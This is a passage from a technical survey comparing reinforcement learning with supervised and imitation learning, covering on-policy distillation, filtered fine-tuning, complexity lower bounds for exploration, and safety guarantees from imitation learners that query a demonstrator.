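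The two losses behave differently when the student can't match the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves half its problems by algebra and the other half by a geometric trick that is too hard for the student. The cloning loss grows without limit as the student's probability of starting the trick approaches zero, so the student attempts it about half the time and fails. If the student always uses algebra, its reverse divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69, because the teacher would have started that way half the time. Trying the trick and failing would increase the divergence, because the student would produce tokens that the teacher would hardly ever write.

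Jin, Min and colleagues show in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that reverse KL makes a student's answers less diverse, and that its training signal is unstable where the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens.

Like DAgger, the method measures how much the student disagrees with the teacher, but not how much reward the disagreement loses. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as arithmetic. The teacher gave its worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that followed predictably from the text before it. To measure the lost reward, as AggreVaTe does, the teacher would have to finish the answer from many different points.

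### Results with a stronger teacher, and without one

The lab's main experiment started from Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60% on the AIME'24 mathematics benchmark after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that further SFT would have needed about two million prompts in all to reach 70%, and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether someone must first generate the teacher's answers. This comparison relies on extending a trend line. The Qwen team measured both of its alternatives, starting from a model that scored 55.0%:

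| Further training | AIME'24 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Distillation requires a teacher, and these figures leave out the computation used to train it. In a second experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained the base model by reinforcement learning, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer gradient steps and with 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning had taken. The two models had the same architecture, so the copy could represent the teacher's policy. The lab concludes that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that learning a strategy already found takes little computation.

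*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers now use on-policy distillation. Other work from 2026 replaces the stronger teacher with self-distillation, in which one model is both teacher and student, but sees extra information when acting as the teacher. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), that information is the reference solution to a maths problem. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant called SDPO, which uses feedback such as error messages.

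In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) show the teacher a demonstration for each prompt. On ToolAlpaca, a benchmark in which a model must choose the right call to a software tool, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks without the demonstration and 100% with it. The demonstration is an example answer to the same question, which makes the 100% less surprising. But the researchers read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them.

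The teacher also stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that training toward a nearby target causes less forgetting. When they taught one model three tasks in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, while with SFT each skill declined as soon as training on the next began. Their derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice, so the derivation doesn't fully explain the results.

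The theory of when student-written data helps does not yet cover these methods. The advantage that Viano and colleagues proved for OVI may well apply to a small student that can't represent its teacher's policy. They also apply the algorithm to step-by-step reasoning. Earlier methods with guarantees had to reweight complete answers, and there are k^T possible answers of T tokens when each token has k options. OVI instead makes T updates, each over k tokens. On-policy distillation also works token by token, but it trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities, so OVI's guarantee doesn't cover it.

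### Fine-tuning on answers that pass a check

Filtered fine-tuning needs only a way to check answers, such as a set of tests for a computer program. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer discards those that fail and trains the next model on the rest with SFT. Repeating this amounts to expert iteration, with sampling and checking in place of tree search.

Let π_ref be the model that wrote the answers, R(y) = 1 if answer y passes and 0 otherwise, and c the share that pass. For any policy π that only writes answers π_ref could also have written,

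J(π) = E[ (π(y)/π_ref(y)) × R(y) ], with y from π_ref.

Every positive number z satisfies z ≥ 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio gives

J(π) ≥ c × ( 1 + E[ log π(y) − log π_ref(y) ] ), with y from the answers that passed.

Only log π(y) depends on the new policy, so SFT on the passing answers maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, derive this bound from older work on reward-weighted regression. The bound is exact only while π equals π_ref on the passing answers, and it loosens as training moves π away from π_ref.

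They illustrate the problem with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, the right one always does, and the data come from pulling each equally often. Right pulls outnumber left pulls two to one among the successes, so a policy fine-tuned on them still pulls left a third of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. The bound guarantees this policy at least 0.79, but it is minus infinity for the best policy, which never pulls left, because the successes include left pulls and that policy gives them probability zero.

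In general, if p is the success rate of an action, one round multiplies the action's probability by p/c. The new average reward is c + Var(p)/c, so a round with a perfect fit never makes the policy worse. This is policy improvement, but a gentler form than in classifier-based policy iteration, which would label the right lever as best and switch to it at once. Filtering gets there by repetition:

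| Rounds | Share of right pulls | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.833 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.900 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.944 |

Each round needs new samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) makes the same point about language models, arguing that without failures in the training data, the model stays near the distribution that produced that data and must sample again to get further.

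A policy can do much better than its bound guarantees. Suppose a model solves one problem in 1% of its attempts, and the check always returns the same result for the same answer. A model that perfectly fits the passing answers then solves the problem every time, although the bound guarantees only 0.01 × (1 + log 100) = 0.056. The levers are different because an action can succeed by luck. For a language model, guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question is like pulling the left lever. Correct guesses pass the check, so the model learns to guess on new questions.

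Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each passing answer by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the model to its probability under π_ref. In the lever problem, this has the same effect as further rounds of sampling, and the policy learns to always pull right. The weights can become extreme for long answers, so the method clips them.

Qin and Springenberg used the weights to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated solutions. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. Another model had written the solutions, so they had to use their own starting model as a stand-in for π_ref. On simulated robots, where they could estimate π_ref from the data, the weights gave little improvement.

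Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary demonstrations fits the same framework. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) rewrites the SFT gradient as that of reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for copying the demonstration exactly, multiplied by 1/π(y|x), which gives more weight to demonstrations the model was less likely to write. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) cancels this factor by multiplying the loss by the model's probability.

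Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that DFT's bound is tighter but find that the model drifts, because training concentrates on examples that are already likely. They add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With 10,000 training examples the average scores were as follows:

| Method | Medical questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.4 | 12.6 |
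| SFT | 33.4 | 16.7 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 27.8 |
| DFT with the penalty | 42.0 | 28.8 |

The penalty did not help everywhere. With 30,000 examples, plain DFT was half a point ahead in mathematics.

### Asking for a high return

Return-conditioned supervised learning keeps failed attempts in the data and labels every recorded action with the total reward that followed. The best-known example is Decision Transformer (2021). After training, the user specifies a high return, and the model predicts the action that would accompany it. This selects good actions when outcomes are deterministic, but when outcomes are random it also selects actions that were followed by a high return only by luck.

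In the earlier example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. In data with equal numbers of each action, every return of 1 comes from the gamble. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore always gambles and averages 0.4, less than the 0.5 averaged by the random policy that collected the data. Weighting each action by its reward gives the gamble a total weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the safe action 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. A policy trained on these weights chooses the safe action 60% of the time and averages 0.52.

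### Why reinforcement learning often still wins

Developers still use reinforcement learning for their strongest models, even if SFT maximises a bound on expected reward. One reason is that a model trained by SFT on passing answers learns nothing directly from failures. Another is that running tests on the model's answers gives new information about each one, which a fixed set of demonstrations can't provide.

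Neither reason applies to the case that Swamy and colleagues examine, where the only data are pairs of answers with a human judgement of which is better. An offline method such as direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on these pairs as a classification problem. The online method first trains a reward model, a classifier that scores whole answers, and then trains the policy on its own answers, using the reward model's scores. The reward model and the new answers add no human judgements to those in the pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods lead to the same policy if optimisation is exact and every reward model corresponds to a policy and vice versa.

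The online route still did better in their experiments, which trained Pythia, a family of small open models, to summarise internet posts. Both routes used the same optimiser (DPO), data and starting model. In the online route, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of data changed. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online route hardly helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier.

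Their explanation is that checking is easier than generating. In a maze, a few examples are enough to learn that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but learning the policy directly requires learning the right direction in every cell. If a simple reward model fits the data, reinforcement learning only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while the offline method searches all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model the same size as the policy.

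Two further tests removed the supposed advantage. In the first, summaries were only two words long, so writing one was about as easy as judging it, and the online route gained only about 1 point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. A reward model for this score must in effect encode every reference, which is enough information to write the summaries. The online route gained nothing, although further offline training raised the score slightly.

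These tests support the explanation because it could have failed them, but they don't prove it. Two-word summaries leave almost no room for early tokens to affect later ones, so the effects proposed by several rival explanations would be weaker too. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that lacks access to the reference may be inaccurate, in which case training against it wouldn't be expected to help. The experiments also compare two ways of using preferences on one task, so they support the same conclusion about SFT and reinforcement learning only by analogy.

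Viano and colleagues offer the strongest alternative. In their theory, interaction can help even when the reward is not simple, and a simple reward alone does not make imitation easy. Their account seems to fit a small student learning from a large teacher better than a model learning from its own successful attempts. When Thinking Machines Lab distilled a policy found by reinforcement learning back into the original model, that model had been able to represent the policy all along, so the difficulty must have been in finding it.

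## How much harder reinforcement learning is than supervised learning

Theorists have tried to measure how much harder it is to find a good policy than to learn one from labels. Compared with supervised learning, reinforcement learning can need more samples, more computation, or more outside information, such as an expert's labels or a good starting distribution. Some problems need few samples but a prohibitive amount of computation, and a little outside information can sometimes replace an enormous number of samples.

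### Classification as reinforcement learning with one step

Any binary classification problem is also a reinforcement learning problem with T = 1. The input is the state, the two labels are the actions, and the reward is 1 for the right label and 0 for the wrong one. The value of a policy is then its accuracy, so a method that solves every reinforcement learning problem also solves every classification problem. Reinforcement learning is therefore at least as hard in general. With two labels, the learner can always infer the right label from the reward, but with ten, a wrong guess leaves nine possibilities, so the learner gets less information than it would from a labelled example.

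Regression can be written as a reinforcement learning problem by making the reward random. Suppose the label y is 0 or 1, the action is a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is 1 with probability 1 − (a − y)² and 0 otherwise. If y is 1 for 70% of the examples with a given input, the average reward is 1 − 0.7(1 − a)² − 0.3a², which is largest at a = 0.7. The best policy is therefore the best regressor under squared error.

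The extra difficulty must come from steps after the first. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) show in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that, for the problems they study, reinforcement learning with a single step (T = 1) is computationally equivalent to regression, because choosing actions at random is sufficient exploration.

### One leaf in a million

Suppose a learner makes 20 left-or-right decisions, and each sequence of decisions leads to a different leaf of a binary tree. One of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A failed episode rules out only one leaf, so a learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 episodes on average to find the reward. Identifying the rewarded leaf takes 20 bits of information, and the first failure provides about 0.0000014 of a bit.

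One demonstration supplies all 20 bits. Restarts along the right path work nearly as well, because PSDP then needs at most 40 short episodes to try both actions at each of the 20 decisions. These restarts help only because someone has chosen the right states. A learner that can return to any state it has already seen gains nothing, because it can't tell which of those states lie on the right path until it finds the reward. A full simulator doesn't help either, since the learner must still check the leaves one by one.

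Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the general bound. "Agnostic" means that the learner only tries to match the best policy in a class Π, with no assumption that the class contains an optimal one. If there are A actions and |S| states and the total reward is at most 1, some classes require on the order of

min{ A^T, |Π|, |S|A } / ε²

samples to get within ε of the best policy, even with a simulator. Supervised learning needs on the order of log|Π|/ε². For a class of 1,048,576 policies, log|Π| is about 14, so the difference is between 14 and a million.

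Reinforcement learning needs more data than supervised learning because each episode tests fewer policies. A labelled example tests every classifier in the class, while an episode tests only the policies that would have taken all the same actions. If each action is chosen uniformly at random from two, a given policy agrees with a one-step episode half the time, but with a 20-step episode only once in 1,048,576 times. Importance sampling is a standard way of evaluating many policies on the same random episodes. For each policy, it uses only the episodes that agree with that policy and multiplies their rewards by A^T to compensate. It needs on the order of A^T log|Π|/ε² episodes. For T = 1, this is the supervised rate multiplied by A.

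This happens even with simple policies. Li numbers the decision points of a tree so that the numbers increase from left to right. Each policy has a threshold c and goes right whenever the number of the current state is below c. Such policies are among the simplest classifiers, and a few labelled examples are enough to learn one. But following one amounts to a binary search for c, so different thresholds lead to different leaves, and together the policies reach all 1,048,576. An expert's label shows whether to go left or right at a decision point, so 20 labels are enough to find the best leaf, whereas the reward shows only whether the leaf reached is the best one.

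Li measures this effect with the spanning capacity of a policy class, which is the largest number of state–action pairs that its policies can together reach at any one step in the worst deterministic environment. Over T steps, the spanning capacity is 2^T for threshold policies but only T + 1 for a class in which each policy always goes left except in one state of its own. With 20 steps, the second class has a spanning capacity of 21, so a trajectory tree that leaves out the branches no policy in the class would follow needs at most 20 × 21 = 420 simulator calls, compared with 2.1 million for the full tree.

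If the spanning capacity is K, a learner with a simulator needs between order K/ε² and order TK log|Π|/ε² samples. Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Li constructs a class for which learning from ordinary episodes takes more samples than any polynomial in K.

### When the learner can recognize its states

A long horizon alone does not make a problem hard. In a combination lock, for example, one action at each step keeps the learner on track and the other takes it off track for good. As in the tree, only one sequence of 20 actions earns the reward, so random actions succeed on average once in 1,048,576 episodes.

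But here all wrong turns lead to the same place. Each step has two states, on track and off track, with two actions in each, so there are at most 80 combinations of state and action. A learner that recognizes the states can always head for a combination it hasn't tried, so it can try them all within 80 episodes. The same approach works in the row of 50 states from the first section, where a learner that knows its position can go to the edge of the explored part and try something new there.

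Now suppose the learner sees a picture instead of the state, and almost never sees the same picture twice. Li proves that the lock then takes exponentially many samples, even with a simulator. At each step, 2^T pictures mean "on track" and nearly 2^(2T) mean "off track". For T = 20, a learner that queries the simulator with a random picture has about a one in a million chance of picking an on-track one. The pictures the simulator returns are nearly always new, so the learner can't tell whether its last action was right.

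A good starting distribution for this problem would restart from an on-track picture half the time and an off-track picture otherwise, which would keep the mismatch coefficient at about 2. But the learner cannot construct that distribution. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that a simulator can't replace such a distribution, and their finding applies to cases like this.

The example is harder than most real problems because the pictures are sorted into the two kinds arbitrarily, so even a supervised learner with labelled pictures couldn't learn to sort new ones. Li contrasts this example with the case where the learner has a class of candidate value functions that includes the optimal one. With resets, the number of samples needed is then polynomial in a measure of coverage and the logarithm of the size of the class. For the picture lock, such a class would have to be so large that even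 the logarithm of its size is exponential in T.

### How much outside information is enough

In the tree, the expert had to supply 20 labels. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, study how few labels a learner needs if it does most of the exploring itself. They assume that the expert's expected future reward in any state is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights. In ordinary regression, about d examples would determine such weights. But earlier work had shown that some reinforcement learning problems require a number of samples exponential in d or T, even when the optimal value function has this form and the learner has a simulator.

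Their algorithm, DELPHI, removes this barrier with a few expert queries and the ability to return to the state it has just left. If it could measure averages exactly, it would work as follows:

1. Consider all the weights that are consistent with the expert's answers so far, and choose the ones that predict the highest value at the start.
2. Run episodes. In each state, use resets to try every action repeatedly. Look for an action whose reward plus the predicted value of the next state equals, on average, the predicted value of the current state, and take it.
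3. If no action fits, ask the expert what to do. The true weights must fit the expert's action, so the answer gives a linear equation that the chosen weights violate. Go back to step 1.
4. If many episodes pass without such a conflict, stop and return the policy.

In the last case, the policy achieves the value predicted by its weights. This is at least the expert's value, because the true weights were always among the candidates and the algorithm chose the weights with the highest predicted value.

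Each answer from the expert provides an equation that the earlier ones don't imply, and there can be at most d + 1 such equations, where d is the number of features. With 50 features, 51 answers are enough, however long the episodes are. When the algorithm has to estimate the averages, the number of queries rises to order d log(B/ε), where B bounds the size of the weights. Amortila and colleagues compare this with roughly dT⁴/ε² for behaviour cloning and AggreVaTe, based on the analyses available at the time.

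The learner still needs on the order of d²T⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ interactions with the environment to explore. For d = 10, T = 10, two actions, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 2 × 10^11, so the result removes an exponential barrier but does not make the method practical. Amortila and colleagues also prove that, on some problems, any learner whose exploration is polynomial needs at least about √d expert queries, and they leave the gap between √d and d open. They point out that a single query solves most of the problems earlier papers had used to prove exponential lower bounds, because the difficulty in those problems is finding one right action among exponentially many.

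Even detailed feedback from an expert may not help if the learner's policy class doesn't contain the expert. Li considers a learner that can ask for Q*(s, a), the exact future reward from taking action a in state s and then following an optimal expert. If the policy class contains the expert, AggreVaTe needs only a polynomial number of queries, regardless of the spanning capacity. If it doesn't, the learner may again need a number of queries proportional to the spanning capacity.

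To prove this, Li hides a rewarded path in a tree and adds a final step where following a complicated rule earns the full reward from almost anywhere. No policy in the class can follow this rule, but the expert knows it, so every action before the last two steps has a value of 1. These values therefore don't reveal the one path that the learner's policies could use. The mountain ledge example had the same problem on a small scale.

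A poor starting distribution can also lead PSDP to choose a bad policy. Suppose the second of two steps has two states, one that the learner always reaches from the real start and one that it never reaches, and half of the restarts begin in each. The policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". Going right gives a reward of 0.9 in the first state and 0 in the second, while going left gives 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Averaged over the restarts, the reward is 0.45 for "always right" and 0.5 for "always left", so PSDP chooses "always left". From the real start it then receives no reward, although "always right" would have received 0.9. Li gives a similar two-step example. Such failures are consistent with the guarantee of Bagnell and colleagues, which includes a term, T²d, to account for restarts in the wrong states.

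Li also proves that in the agnostic setting, no algorithm can always learn efficiently from a starting distribution and ordinary episodes, even when the distribution satisfies a strong coverage condition. The ability to return to states already seen is not enough by itself either. A learner with both can solve problems with few underlying states using a number of samples polynomial in the measure of coverage.

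### When there are enough samples but not enough time

Real pictures are less arbitrary than those in the lock. A Block Markov decision process, or Block MDP, is the standard model of an environment with complicated observations but simple dynamics. It has a small number of hidden states, and no two states can produce the same observation. For example, a robot in a building with ten rooms might have a camera that never takes the same picture twice, but every picture shows which room the robot is in. A decoder is a rule that maps pictures to rooms. The learner doesn't know the right decoder, only a class Φ that contains it, such as all neural networks of a certain size. If it knew the decoder, it would face an ordinary problem with ten states.

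A learner in a Block MDP needs a number of episodes that is polynomial in the number of hidden states, the number of actions, T and log|Φ|, and doesn't depend on the number of possible pictures. The problem's sample complexity is therefore much like that of supervised learning. But the general method that achieves this checks the decoders one by one, and the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size.

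Proving that this computation is hard would not be very informative, because learning a decoder from labelled pictures can also be hard in the worst case, although deep learning often manages it in practice. Golowich and colleagues therefore ask whether reinforcement learning is harder than the matching regression problem. In that problem, each picture has a label of 0 or 1, for example recording whether the robot found a charger within a minute, and the probability of a 1 depends only on the room. The task is to predict this probability for new pictures.

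The other problem in the comparison is reward-free exploration, in which the learner must find a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as often as any policy could. The result depends on an assumption about a cryptography problem called learning parity with noise. A secret selects some of n positions. Each example consists of n random bits and one extra bit, which records whether an odd number of the selected bits are 1. If the extra bit is always correct, the secret can be found quickly with linear algebra. If it is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ, nobody knows a fast method. The assumption is that the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of 1/δ as δ shrinks.

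A simplified version of the construction has two steps and two rooms, numbered 0 and 1. The robot starts in either with equal probability, and its first action either keeps it there or moves it to the other room. Each observation has three parts:

- n random bits.
- A masked bit. This is the noisy parity of the random bits, flipped once more if the robot is in room 1.
- An encrypted copy of the room number. It ensures that the observation determines the room, but it is unreadable without the secret.

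In the regression problem, the label gives imperfect information about the room, so the learner can use it to undo the flip for room 1 and get an ordinary example of noisy parity. If δ = 0.01 and the label agrees with the room 90% of the time, the resulting bit is correct 50.8% of the time.

The explorer has no labels. It only knows how the two rooms in an episode are related, because it chose the action. It can combine the two masked bits so that the room number cancels out, but this also combines their noise, and the result is right only 50.02% of the time. Combining the noise reduces the useful signal from order δ to order δ², and under the assumption, the weaker signal takes disproportionately longer to exploit. The explorer can't avoid this work, because a policy that reliably ends in room 0 has to recognize the first room, and its choices would therefore provide the labels needed to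 recover the secret.

In this small version, random actions already reach each room half the time, so exploration is harder than regression only if the explorer must reach each room with nearly the highest possible probability. The full construction has a longer horizon, and random actions seldom reach some of its states. For any power C, Golowich and colleagues obtain a family of Block MDPs in which exploration takes at least (TAS log|Φ|)^C times as long as regression, where S is the number of hidden states.

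If the assumption holds, the gap can therefore exceed any fixed polynomial. Regression is easy only on data that could arise in one of these environments, and may be hard on other data that fit the same decoders. This restriction seems fair, since a reinforcement learner would naturally produce data of the first kind. A greater limitation is that the environments come from cryptography. The theorem rules out a general method for turning every Block MDP into regression, but it does not establish whether a real robot's camera images are difficult in this way.

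Their second theorem is about learners that seek a reward and can call an accurate regression oracle without adding to their running time. Under a different cryptographic assumption, there are Block MDPs where such a learner still needs exponential time, unless the oracle is exponentially accurate. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution over hidden states at each step. The learner can't compare two sequences to create a label that depends on the hidden state, so every regression problem it can set up has a trivial answer and the oracle doesn't help. Regression is also hard in these environments, so the theorem shows that this oracle is insufficient, not that exploration takes more computation than regression.

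### Which supervised problem is hard enough

If regression on single pictures isn't enough, some other supervised problem might be. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* looks for a minimal oracle, one that makes exploration of Block MDPs tractable and that any successful exploration algorithm could be used to implement. It calls regression on single pictures one-context regression, because each prediction depends on one picture. In two-context regression, each example is a pair of pictures, and the probability that its label is 1 depends on the rooms in both.

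For example, the learner can predict whether one picture was taken right after another. It makes its own labels for this task, giving a 1 to pairs from real transitions and a 0 to pairs whose second picture comes from a different episode. Once trained, it can predict which pictures tend to follow which. Pictures with the same pattern of predictions behave as if they came from the same room, so the learner can group them. It then rewards itself for reaching each group in turn and uses PSDP to learn a policy for doing so. It repeats this for each step of the episode, starting from the policies it learned for earlier steps.

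This makes two-context regression sufficient for exploration in ordinary episodes. The paper proves that it is also necessary by reusing the earlier trick of guessing a number. For a pair of pictures with label y, the explorer sees the first picture and chooses a number a. It then sees the second picture with probability 1 − (a − y)² and a blank screen otherwise. To reach a particular room as often as possible, the explorer must guess the average y given the first picture and that room. A successful explorer has such a policy for every room, and one-context regression can learn which policy to use for a given second picture. The proof requires a regularity condition: every decoder in the class must recognize two particular hidden states, such as the blank screen.

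The paper proves necessity only for the strict form of exploration, in which the policies must reach each state with nearly the highest possible probability. It is an open question whether a weaker oracle would be enough for a learner that only has to earn a high reward. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the exponents are too large for practical use.

With resets, one-context regression is sufficient. Suppose the learner has saved 100 pictures from one step and has four actions. It repeatedly resets to a random saved picture, takes a random action and records the picture that follows. For each of the 400 combinations of saved picture and action, it then trains a regressor to predict whether a new picture came from that combination. The regressor needs only the new picture as input, because the saved one is fixed. Under the cryptographic assumption, one-context regression is not enough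 without resets, so resets provably make the computation easier. In the tree, however, returning to states already seen did not reduce the number of samples needed.

One-context regression may still be more than the learner needs here, because the paper proves only that its noise-free version is necessary.

These results don't extend to all environments with simple dynamics. In a Low-Rank MDP, the probability of the next observation is a sum of d products, each with one factor that depends on the current state and action and another that depends on the next observation. Block MDPs are a special case, and the building with ten rooms and four actions has d = 40. Unlike in a Block MDP, the next picture in a Low-Rank MDP can give information about the previous room even when the picture's own room is known. The regressor may then be unable to represent which combination produced a picture.

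The paper gives evidence that this difficulty is real by constructing Low-Rank MDPs in which one-context regression has a fast algorithm, because the decoders are linear threshold rules, but efficient exploration would break a standard type of encryption, even with resets. Polynomially many samples are enough, so the obstacle is computation. When the paper appeared in February 2025, the only oracle-based algorithm for exploring Low-Rank MDPs in ordinary episodes relied on min-max optimization, which trains two sets of parameters against each other and is generally less reliable than minimizing a single loss.

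### What the earlier reductions were given

None of this contradicts the reductions in the earlier sections, which obtain their training data from information that the hard examples withhold. Langford and Zadrozny made the same reservation about their own result. The tree with 20 decisions shows how much each kind of information is worth:

| Method | What the learner is given | Work that remains in the tree |
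|---|---|---|
| Trajectory trees | A simulator | About 2.1 million calls for one full tree |
| PSDP | Restarts along the right path | 20 choices between two actions |
| Langford and Zadrozny's 2005 reduction | An optimal policy that finishes each episode | 20 choices between two actions |
| Behaviour cloning | One recorded demonstration | Copying 20 labels |
| Expert iteration with an eight-move search | A simulator | Reaching one of the last eight decisions on the right path by luck |

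The first and last methods don't receive the location of the leaf in any form, so they have to search for it. PSDP depends heavily on the quality of its restarts. If they were spread evenly over the 524,288 states at the last decision, only one in 524,288 would begin in the right state, and the learner would have to search as well. A large mismatch coefficient describes this situation.

The computational results follow the same pattern. Golowich and colleagues list three cases in which reinforcement learning in Block MDPs reduces to one-context regression. The first is T = 1. The second is learning from a dataset that already covers the relevant states, so the learner doesn't need to explore. The third is an environment with no randomness in its hidden states, where fixed sequences of actions can reach every state. In that case, the learner can create useful labels by comparing the results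 of different sequences, and discard sequences that add nothing new. Outside these cases, the additional computation is spent finding policies that reach every hidden state. PSDP assumes these policies are given.

Filtered fine-tuning of language models depends on a similar advantage. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts will produce a correct answer after about 100 tries, because its earlier training has ruled out most bad answers. If it succeeds once in a million, it has to search for a correct answer much as the learner searches the tree, and the supervised step has nothing to train on until the model finds one.

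## Safety guarantees that the supervised frame makes available

The expert labels and starting distributions that make the earlier reductions efficient also make their results easier to check. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer has a reward function and a policy that scores well on it, but often doesn't know what a good policy would do. In imitation learning, the developer also has a dataset that people can inspect before training, a loss whose average can be estimated from a sample, and a specific policy to compare the learner with.

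Suppose a deterministic learner makes the same choices as a deterministic expert throughout 3,000 recorded expert episodes that were not used in training. If the learner departed from the expert in a fraction p of episodes, it would pass this test with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is below 5% once p exceeds 0.1%. The symmetry that Foster and colleagues proved means that the same p applies to episodes the learner runs itself. With 95% confidence, therefore, no event is more than 0.1 percentage points more likely under the learner than under the expert. This bound covers crashes and every other kind of harm, without anyone having to list the harmful events in advance.

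The calculation assumes that the learner will work in the same environment as the expert, with the same mix of starting states. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is also wide if the expert crashes only once in a million trips.

### Staying close to a demonstrator

The test above also needs independent episodes, so the environment must restart. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that never gets a restart, such as a driving program with only one car. The learner has no separate training phase, and at every step it either acts or lets the demonstrator choose the action.

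The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. At each step it does the following:

1. Update the weight of each model according to how well it predicted the demonstrator's past choices.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
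4. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

For example, suppose two models remain. One predicts that the demonstrator goes left with probability 0.7 and right with 0.3, and the other gives each direction 0.5. The learner goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with 0.3, and asks with 0.2. It never asks when the models agree exactly and always asks when they are certain of different actions.

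Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of actions, and θ_k the probability of asking at step k. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that

E[ Σ_k θ_k³ ] ≤ S, where S = |A| (24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum runs over an unlimited lifetime, so the learner must query the demonstrator less and less often, although it may never stop. Queries become rarer because the learner makes them only when plausible models give different predictions, and the demonstrator's answers are then evidence against the wrong models.

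The same facts explain why an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the learner:

1. While the true model is on the shortlist, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's own. Asking adds at most θ_k times the demonstrator's probability. The total is therefore at most 1 + θ_k times what it would be if the demonstrator were acting.
2. Over t steps these factors multiply to at most exp(θ_1 + … + θ_t). This limits how much likelier any sequence of events can become.
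3. The bound on the cubes keeps the sum of the θ_k to about t^(2/3) S^(1/3) in a typical run.

If an event has a very small probability p under the demonstrator, allowing for untypical runs gives a probability under the learner of roughly

t²S / log³(1/p)

at most, plus α/w for the chance that the true model drops off the shortlist. (The exact theorem has further logarithmic terms.) An action that the demonstrator would never take is one that the learner never takes either, as long as the true model remains.

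In a small simulation, the learner acted as a travel agent, recommending restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features. Each of the 12 probabilities of a "yes" was 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gave 3^12 = 531,441 possible models. A client would leave once there was strong evidence that the recommendations came from the wrong distribution. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the learner made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client left.

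The theorem guarantees almost nothing about this simulation. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, as in the runs, and equal prior weights, S is about 2 × 10^50, although the sum of cubes can't exceed 32,768. The bound on unlikely events would be informative only for p below about e^(−6 × 10^19). The theorem shows that such a guarantee is possible without restarts, but the evidence that the method can be efficient comes from the simulation.

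Much of this weakness comes from the Bayesian assumption. Since α must be well below w, S grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴. With equal weights on a million models, 1/w⁴ is 10^24. A developer could instead include every program that runs in linear time and give shorter programs more weight, but a demonstrator who takes 1,000 bits to describe would then have a prior weight of around 2^(−1000). Watching the demonstrator before the learner starts can raise the true model's weight considerably. Choosing α still requires an estimate of w, and Cohen and colleagues have no general method for making one.

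A more basic objection is that no practical list of models will contain an exact model of a human. If the true model is missing, every model on the shortlist may predict the same action, one the demonstrator would never take, and the learner will take it without asking. Cohen and colleagues accept that their assumption is often infeasible. They consider it plausible that if the best available approximation rarely causes a certain bad event, the learner will rarely cause it too, but they don't prove this.

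### Asking for help during training

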